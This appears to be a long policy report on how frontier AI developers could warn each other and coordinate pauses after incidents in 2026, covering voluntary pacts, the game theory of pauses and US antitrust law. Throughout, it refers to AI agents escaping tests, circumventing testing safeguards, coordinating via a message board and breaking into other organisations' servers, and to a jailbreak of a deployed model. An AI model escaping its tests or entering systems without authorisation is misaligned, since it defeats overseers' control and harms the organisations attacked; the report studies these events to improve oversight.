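3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*^*L*) + *d*^*L*, or *d*^*L* ≥ 1/3.

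The pause can hold as long as the others detect cheating within ten weeks if *d* is 0.9, or within one week if *d* is 0.5. A fixed end date is worse still, because nobody has a reason to keep the promise in the last week, and once everyone expects that, nobody has a reason to keep it in the week before either. Ending the pause when developers reach a safety threshold would be safer than ending it on a date they all know.

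These figures depend heavily on what cheating is worth. If a week of secret training were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because it gave the cheating developer a lasting lead, the others would have to detect it within two weeks even with *d* at 0.9. Inspectors already inside the company might manage that, but rivals who had to wait for the next product release almost certainly would not. The other developers have no power to penalise the cheating developer alone, so they could respond only by resuming their own work, which would end the pause.

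## The White House Accord, the planned standards authority and other pacts of 2026

Developers would need someone to call them, and an agreed reason for the call, to pause together or even to warn one another reliably. In the second half of 2026, companies and governments announced several agreements and plans that could have supplied both, but most deal with how each company controls its own models. The Paris Declaration of 9 November comes closest to requiring developers to warn others, but published accounts mention no deadline or penalty.

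### The White House Accord

Nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with President Trump on 29 September, and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page Accord with him, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026).

The accord's four commitments would each apply if an agent at one of the six companies escaped from a test. The company's internal controls should detect the escape, because they must cover models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this wording to the breaches that three of the signatories had disclosed. An internal team would then check whether the controls worked and whether engineers had fixed the problem, and an outside auditor would make its own assessment. An independent board committee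 would receive both sets of reports and make sure that the company carried out the repairs.

This could help the company that had the incident. At OpenAI, an internal team with a duty to follow up might have told managers in July how significant the agents' message board was. But all four steps take place inside the company or with a firm it has hired. The National Law Review notes that the companies need not publish the audits, and that the Accord does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. A competitor with the same flaw would learn of it only if the company chose to share that information.

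The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Hiscott and Hendrycks think this could be the most important part of the Accord if it also shields the companies from antitrust claims. It is less useful after an incident. People who meet regularly know whom to phone, but a quarterly meeting would not have helped on 5 July, when OpenAI was two days from restarting its tests. The companies could write an emergency procedure at one of these meetings without amending the Accord.

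It is also unclear who would call the companies together. Trump told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Reuters expected him to make Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI adviser, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Someone of that rank could probably reach all six companies within an hour and might know things about an attack that they do not. But the Accord would not let him demand answers, and engineers may speak less freely to an intelligence chief than to one another.

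On 3 December officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

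The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. Those standards are internal, so the six companies could each write different ones. None of the deadlines is for warning competitors or meeting after an incident.

One item at the December meeting looked more like consultation. AI companies had recently made discoveries relevant to cryptography, the techniques that keep data and communications secret. The officials and companies restated the government's assessment that these discoveries did not present an immediate and widespread threat. Competitors and officials gave the public a common answer to a safety question, but the government had already reached that assessment, so this is little evidence that the group could reach one together during an emergency.

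### A standards authority without the government

The plan for a standards authority followed the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. After Amazon's researchers jailbroke the model, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placed it and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight. TechCentral reported that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Anthropic said the researchers had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which less capable rival models could also do.

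The US government can evidently take an American company's model off the market within hours, at least by stretching a law meant for physical goods. The episode is also a good argument for consultation. Other developers could have given their own models the same request and reported the results within a day, which might have changed Lutnick's order or shortened the two weeks. He would have had to treat their answers with caution, because a developer might have denied that its model could do the same in order to avoid export controls and win customers while Fable was unavailable.

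In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under government oversight. Developers would fund it and the US government would back it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, but start-ups and universities would be exempt.

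Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Hassabis's proposal was mainly about releases. Developers would use a managed patching process to fix flaws found after release, which might have suited the Fable case. The proposal would have done less about the summer's break-ins, which all happened during tests, some with models that were not close to release.

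OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies aimed to launch the body by early 2027 and do not appear to have confirmed a launch, so it is safest to treat it as a plan.

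According to Stan, the authority's rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors. The reporting standards could help consultation most, since they could set a deadline for the first notice and require the authority to pass urgent news to other members. An authority that received reports from several developers could also spot what the incidents had in common. If Anthropic had reported its three cases to such a body on 24 July, the staff would have seen Irregular's name and could have asked the other members that day whether they used the same tester. If certification covered testing companies as well as auditors, the staff might already have known which members did.

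It is less clear what would happen to a member that did not report. Stan reports that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and expulsion can end a firm's business. A developer, by contrast, could leave the new authority and keep selling its models.

The three companies have apparently not published rules on who could call an emergency meeting or how members would vote. Hassabis's July version partly addressed this by giving independent technical experts most of the seats on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Such a board could call a meeting even if the developer where the incident began objected. It is unclear whether the September plan keeps the independent majority. Without it, the three founders might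 have to agree to investigate one of themselves.

### Amodei's coordination step

Amodei made a broader proposal in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he wanted frontier developers to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for these discussions.

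A limit on the rate of progress could make a pause easier to agree on, though it would apply all the time and so would not specify what developers should do when an agent escapes. If one developer stopped work after an incident and its rivals could advance only slowly, it would fall less far behind, and a rival would gain less by carrying on. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided the companies could check that everyone was keeping to the limit.

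Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He also said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would slow because safety work such as monitoring takes time and money. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI would accept a joint pause after another company's incident.

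Another part of Amodei's plan may matter more in the first hours after an incident. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators lasting access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An auditor who reads the records once a year would find an escaped agent months late, but an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices might have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

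Such an evaluator could also be the independent caller that developers would need if they did not trust the originating developer to report itself. Its contract would have to let it call other companies, or at least a convener, without its employer's permission. Neither company seems to have promised this. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that until the companies make their measures firm and public, independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move.

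Amodei also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on models that improve themselves harder still, and a full pause the hardest. The list, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, doesn't include a duty to warn one another of incidents. That would probably be one of the easier agreements, because a government can warn another that an agent has escaped without slowing its own companies.

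### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and online. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives a list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office, with six states, ten companies and four other organisations.

| States | Companies | Other organisations |
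|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Several governments attended the meeting without signing. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Their governments are not on the Canadian list, although Global News names Japan as an endorser. In his post on the meeting, Macron claimed commitments from everyone on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). His claim overstated the agreement, since not every government there had signed.

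The signatories agreed to develop early-warning systems and exchange information about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control. This is a better trigger for consultation than most of the legal definitions because it does not require death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. It would arguably have covered the server takeover of 5 July, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the takeover was "serious".

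Accounts of the declaration also leave out who receives a warning. If OpenAI told only the French government, it could reasonably say that it had given a warning, even though Anthropic had heard nothing. Libnanews (2026) found no timetable or sanctions regime in the French presidency's communiqué.

The companies also made a commitment about switching off models, but reports of it differ. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a promise to shut down their systems when things go wrong, partly to "formulate collective responses to emerging threats". Arab 48 and Libnanews describe a promise to build a way to interrupt a model. This weaker version seems more likely, since a company is unlikely to promise to switch off a product without saying who decides when. Even so, the mention of collective responses is the clearest sign in any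 of these pacts that companies might discuss an incident together.

The declaration's one advantage over the Accord is that both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. Hugging Face would have had no place in the Accord's group when it discovered the July intrusion, but in Paris it joined as an equal of OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it. However, the Accord includes all four developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems, while Google and Meta did not sign in Paris. Irregular, the tester in most of the cases, signed neither, so a warning about its open internet connection would have had to come from a client.

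### A proposal to convene states

About twenty countries proposed a more formal arrangement in a joint statement at the UN on 22 September. They wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That last phrase makes this one of the few public proposals from that year to include both a power to call a meeting and a trigger for using it.

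Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and others wrote it in response to the summer's breaches. They cited capable AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their capability trigger might have missed those events, because Anthropic's models did not need to cross any new threshold to use the internet connection left open in their tests. A trigger based on unauthorised access would fit better.

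The institution would also bring together governments, which do not have the logs. Governments could ask their own companies for the logs, but that adds a step when time matters most, and many signatories have no frontier developer. A meeting of states is better suited to the weeks after an incident, when governments may be considering whether to change the law. On the same day, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, so the country with the most frontier developers is unlikely to attend soon.

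### The pacts compared

In the table, "not specified" means that the published accounts give no rule. The authority's rules may become clearer if it launches.

| | White House Accord | Planned standards authority | Amodei's coordination step | Paris Declaration | Institution proposed at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | six American companies | planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others not specified | frontier developers, with help from democratic governments | six states, ten companies, four other organisations | UN member states |
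| Convener | not specified | not specified | not specified | not specified | the institution |
| Trigger | none, since meetings are regular | not specified | not specified | serious cyber and control incidents, for warnings only | a capability threshold |
| Duty to share | none towards competitors | incident-reporting standards planned; recipients not specified | not specified | early warnings; recipients not specified | not specified |
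| Concurrence rule | not specified | not specified | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Consequence of refusal | none stated | not specified | not specified | none stated | not specified |

Suppose Company A, whose agent entered a hospital's servers on a Friday night, had signed every pact open to companies. By Saturday, A's internal controls should have detected the escape, and its engineers should be able to switch the agent off. A should also give someone an early warning. If the standards authority existed, A might have to report to it too. But nobody would have to arrange a call with Companies B, C and D, and those companies would not have to join one.

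In the following weeks, A's auditor could examine why the controls failed, the board committee could demand repairs, and all the signatories could discuss the lessons at their next regular meeting. The pacts of 2026 are therefore better suited to finding out what went wrong than to preventing a repeat elsewhere over the weekend.

Developers could fix most of this with a one-page supplement that names a person on call at each company, lists the kinds of event that require a call and sets a deadline of a few hours. They could write it without deciding anything about pauses, speed limits or legal penalties, though they would still want their lawyers to approve it.

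### The case for starting without a law

Voluntary pacts can start sooner than laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it, whereas the Accord's signatories agreed to have their auditors in place about three months after signing. That difference matters if incidents keep happening every few weeks, but it matters less if the first version of a pact leaves out what an emergency requires, as the Accord's does.

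Supporters also argue that developers know things regulators do not. The National Law Review notes that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the Accord balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Expertise is a strong argument for letting developers' engineers decide what to check after an escape, but a weaker one for letting the originating developer decide whether to tell anyone, because that choice depends more on its interests than on its knowledge.

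Legislators can also use a pact as a draft. The Accord's signatories agreed that it may make sense over time to turn its steps into laws or regulations, and the National Law Review says it may matter more as a model for regulation than as a regulation. Legislators could do this with internal controls and audits, but they cannot copy an emergency procedure that the companies have not written, and they would have no record of how one had worked.

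### Penalties and the record of earlier promises

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objected that comparable international bodies worked because ignoring them carried penalties. His examples were the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee on banking. He told TechCentral that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

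The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls on money laundering, and banks and governments then make it harder to do business with them. An AI authority could similarly name members that hid incidents, and large customers or insurers might act on that information. This would work only if someone discovered the incidents and customers had another supplier they liked as much.

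David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected the risks. Critics replied, according to The News International, that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The critics' argument is stronger when it comes to consultation, because a warning is meant to prevent a second incident. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI may encourage developers to be more careful, but it also gives them a legal reason to tell competitors less.

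Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, rejected the voluntary approach. He told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would greatly change incident response, because an official would learn of a failure without relying on the company to disclose it.

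Earlier promises give some evidence of how long voluntary pacts last. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from leading AI companies that included testing and progress towards information sharing. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the companies that had signed by then whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

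This silence does not show that the promise was abandoned. Four months after that election, the Frontier Model Forum's members had a working agreement to share information, even though the administration that had asked for it was gone. The White House pledge may have had little to do with the agreement. The same article reported progress on testing and cybersecurity, but more work was needed on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. Companies seem to have moved faster on the work they could do privately, which is a poor sign for a duty to disclose incidents.

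### Smaller companies and Chinese developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a few powerful companies in one country would set both the standards and the speed of progress. Smaller American companies made a similar complaint in August, when the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about rules for frontier models and kept those rules private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Wheeler adds that a process limited to the companies lets governments appear to be doing something.

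Hassabis's plan would answer part of this objection through its independent board and its exemption for start-ups. The Paris Declaration answers more of it, because Cohere and several other smaller companies signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Gomez's complaint is stronger against speed limits than against emergency calls. A small developer has good reason to fear rules that its largest competitors write, but it loses nothing when they warn one another about an escaped agent, as long as the small developer also gets the warning. The companies could keep the first call small and send the resulting technical notice to anyone who runs a similar model.

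Chinese developers are a harder problem. None of them signed the Accord or the Paris Declaration, and Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get them to submit their models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, called the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Sharing a warning requires much less cooperation than a slowdown, but a foreign competitor could learn how to attack American systems from a detailed one, so developers would probably share only what others needed to check.

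Some Chinese companies also disagree about what makes AI safe. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology, and he released his company's latest model as open source. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. This also limits some of the companies that signed in Paris. Mistral, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models, so after an incident it could switch off only the copies on its own servers.

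## The antitrust dispute: what rivals may discuss and agree

Before American developers agreed to hold emergency calls, their lawyers would want to know whether the calls could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. A call on which developers only share facts about an escaped agent is very probably lawful, but if they also agree on that call to all stop training, the agreement might be illegal even if the danger is real. Much of the argument in 2026 was confused because people used "safety cooperation" to mean both sharing facts and agreeing to stop training.

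### When a court will find an agreement

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to pause does not violate it. Agreement is harder to establish when nobody signed anything. US courts then look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, which a jury can infer from what the companies said and did. Similar behaviour is not enough. The Supreme Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that a lawsuit needs facts pointing to an agreement. If five developers suspend the same kind of test in the week after an agent escapes, each may have decided alone after reading the same news. A private call among the five the night before they stopped would be evidence of an agreement.

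Developers who hear the same facts while consulting one another may sensibly reach the same conclusion, which can look like an agreement to an outsider. They can't remove that risk, but they can keep evidence that each decided for itself.

Courts weigh most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". The law firm Holland & Knight traces the modern version to Ohio v. American Express (2018). The plaintiff must show harm to competition, the defendants can answer by showing a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive way to achieve that benefit. A few kinds of agreement, including limits on output and, best known, price-fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning the court does not consider the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on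 output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety is an unreliable defence even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

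Developers could instead argue that cooperation that makes each company's model safer also makes it a better product, because customers want a model that does not break into hospitals. A court can count that as a benefit to competition. The argument is stronger for sharing information about a flaw than for agreeing to a pause, because a pause delays customers' next model and mostly benefits people who have bought nothing. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient towards monitored pauses that follow a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders.

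### Five acts, graded by legal risk

The grades in the table are judgements, since no ruling on AI developers settles them. They draw on Felstead's analysis of pauses and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which distinguishes sharing technical information about threats from discussing output and release dates.

| Act | Example | Legal risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
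| Sharing a vulnerability | Company A describes the flaw its agent used to escape | low | adding plans for the product that has the flaw |
| Sharing an incident report | A sends a timeline of the hospital break-in | low to moderate | details of unreleased models, customers or delays |
| Adopting a common safeguard | all developers block internet access during hacking tests | moderate | costs that shut out small rivals, or a promise to do no more than the rule requires |
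| Disclosing a training schedule | A tells Company B when its next large run starts | high | B giving its own dates in return |
| Agreeing to pause | A, B and C promise to stop training for six weeks | very high | penalties for restarting early |

Vulnerabilities are the safest subject because the government has already addressed a similar kind of exchange. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber-threat information, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were not referring to exchanges of prices, costs or strategic plans.

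Felstead lists sharing incidents and near misses as a useful form of cooperation, because it stops companies from repeating one another's mistakes. But an incident report usually contains commercial information too. A full account of the Hugging Face breach would have described an unreleased OpenAI model and, by late July, a halt in its training. A company can remove most of this information by writing "an internal model" and leaving out the effect on its launch plans.

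Joint standards are common and usually lawful, but companies have used them against rivals. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down approval of plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, argues similarly that an AI company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can clear it. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing the safeguard and leaving everyone free to exceed it or get the same protection another way. They should also avoid jointly dropping a supplier. A shared rule that testers must keep models off the internet is much easier to defend than a joint decision to stop using Irregular, which could look like a boycott.

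Courts would normally judge the disclosure of a training schedule by its effects, because they do not treat every exchange of information as illegal. But the disclosure would be hard to justify. B does not need the date of A's next run to repair a flaw, and B could use it to judge how hard it has to race. If someone needs to know the date for safety reasons, A can tell an evaluator who will not pass it on.

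The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead sees little concern if developers pause voluntarily and a significantly higher risk if they contract with each other to pause. Separate contracts with the same auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another's product. Features such as duties to notify, verification and penalties make a promise to pause believable, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. This problem is acute for a pause in short stages, since each company would keep pausing only because the others did.

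### Whether safety talks need a waiver

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because he wanted rivals to discuss more than incidents. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that coordination could extend to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. These subjects are much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), but he did not think officials had to join the talks.

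*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a day after Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, Chris Lehane, who runs its policy work, acknowledged that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. Anthropic took part in that work, so it evidently did not think every safety conversation needed an exemption either. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less about the law than about how much they want to coordinate.

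Some companies wanted more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, rejected any waiver. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, because their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that they also had commercial reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to large liability claims and customers prefer predictable models. He also objected to sending evaluators to police competitors that were not at the frontier.

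This is sound advice for a company acting alone. But Sacks also suggested that the simplest way for the two companies to avoid superintelligence was to make a pact against it. If two leading rivals took him literally, their agreement would be the kind most clearly at risk under Section 1, and his post would not protect them. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. An official's mere presence at the Accord's regular meetings could not provide immunity either.

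Several critics of an antitrust exemption think developers can hold safety talks without one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose structuring the talks without one until real leadership arrives in Washington. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that existing avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the dispute suggests. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

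The critics are probably right about the first call after an incident. The best counterargument is that a company can be right about the law and still spend years proving it. Felstead points out that the company's lawyers must consider private class actions and suits by state attorneys general, and a federal promise not to prosecute would prevent neither. That is a reason for clearer rules, but it does not show that developers need an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown.

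### The cartel charge

Sacks told the two chief executives to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, also objected that a few powerful companies would decide how fast everyone moves. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, names Gomez among critics of the large developers' proposals, which some think are partly meant to entrench the leading companies.

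Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites Amodei's remark that government mediation would help "for antitrust reasons" and infers that he knew the talks would otherwise be a legal problem. It adds that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. The remark about mediation is weaker evidence than the column suggests, because an honest company would also ask whether its plan was legal.

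The leading developers could profit from a joint slowdown even if there were no danger. Each spends heavily on training mainly because the others do, so if they all spent less, they could keep their customers and save the money. Some also own stakes in rivals, which gives them less reason to compete hard against those rivals. According to aicentral, in July Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon had a stake in Anthropic.

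However, a slowdown that covers only the leading companies would work poorly as a cartel. Townhall's column estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders stopped for six weeks and Meta did not, they would lose about a third of that lead. To keep it, they would need the slowdown to bind the companies behind them too. The cartel charge is therefore much stronger against a plan that combines a joint slowdown with licensing or testing rules for everyone else than against a short pause by the companies whose models are dangerous. It is weak against an emergency warning, particularly one that small developers also receive.

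### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is Buist v. Anthropic, number 3:26-cv-10693. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent individuals in the United States who bought subscriptions from 12 September onwards, according to Arab 48.

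The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Stan writes that it contains no internal documents, and that the plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this theory, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. The plaintiffs also argue that requesting a waiver showed that the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one showed intent.

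*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began with a statement in July. In it, senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

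The alleged agreement looks vague. Musk's "Dario is right" is an endorsement that doesn't specify what xAI would stop, for how long or on what condition. The plaintiffs may do better if they can obtain records of the weeks of talks that Lehane confirmed. They would also have to show that the subscriptions got worse because of an agreement, not because each company was repairing its own safeguards.

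Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers, because a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the loss. If, hypothetically, 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. Felstead warned of treble damages and class actions in June, less than three months before the subscribers sued.

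xAI, which the case names as SpaceXAI, tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this in late October. In the latest known step, a judge refused to separate xAI, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November. This procedural ruling does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

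Even if the plaintiffs won everything they asked for, developers could probably still hold an emergency call. According to Arab 48, the plaintiffs want an injunction that would bar joint limits on development speed, computing and training capacity, and release dates, but would leave each company free to take its own safety measures. Developers who used the call to warn one another about an escaped agent would not be setting any of those limits.

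### The Justice Department and the FTC

The Justice Department has been the more encouraging of the two agencies. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested in September that existing law could allow coordination on safety. He said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. The department was also considering new guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq.

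Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. His suspicion is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, but it leaves unclear what a company may say on an emergency call.

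The two agencies used to have general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge, but the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to aicentral, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing by July. Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance in November.

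The FTC has a separate inquiry into AI safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The inquiry does not concern collusion, but it could still affect consultation. A company that asks the FTC for antitrust advice about an incident may be giving facts to an agency that is also examining its safety practices, so it might prefer to ask the Justice Department.

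### Legal protections and their limits

| Protection | What it offers | Main limit | Help on the night of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | the agency's view of a plan the companies describe | private plaintiffs and states can still sue | only if the companies obtained it in advance |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | the rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages after notification | does not cover most limits on members' own research or sales | some, for a venture already registered |
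| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | an exemption for exchanging cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures | temporary, and limited to cybersecurity | good, if it is in force |
| New exemption | whatever Congress allows | none in force as of September 2026 | depends on the text |

A review letter would suit a standing consultation mechanism best. Developers could tell the Justice Department what would trigger a consultation, what they would discuss and what confidentiality rules they would follow, then ask whether it would challenge the arrangement. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured this over an antitrust exemption, and one stressed that the answer must come promptly. In March 2020 the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic-related cooperation within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Even seven days is too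 long once an agent has escaped, so developers should apply beforehand. A favourable letter would not bind a judge in a private lawsuit, though Mondaq notes that courts can find agency guidance persuasive.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures what Holland & Knight call only partial protection. A venture that notifies both agencies within 90 days of signing its agreement can limit its liability to actual damages, which would reduce the hypothetical $360 million award above to $120 million. The Act might suit a shared laboratory that studies why agents escape. It is a poor fit for a pause because it does not protect agreements that restrict members' marketing, or most agreements that restrict their other research.

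The 2015 cybersecurity Act comes closest to what the originating developer needs in the first hours. If an agent broke into a hospital, the Act would let developers exchange the addresses the agent used and ways of blocking it, but not information about future competitive planning. The Act would help little with an incident involving biological weapons. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress then revived it for a limited period, so developers would need to check whether it is still in force at the end of 2026.

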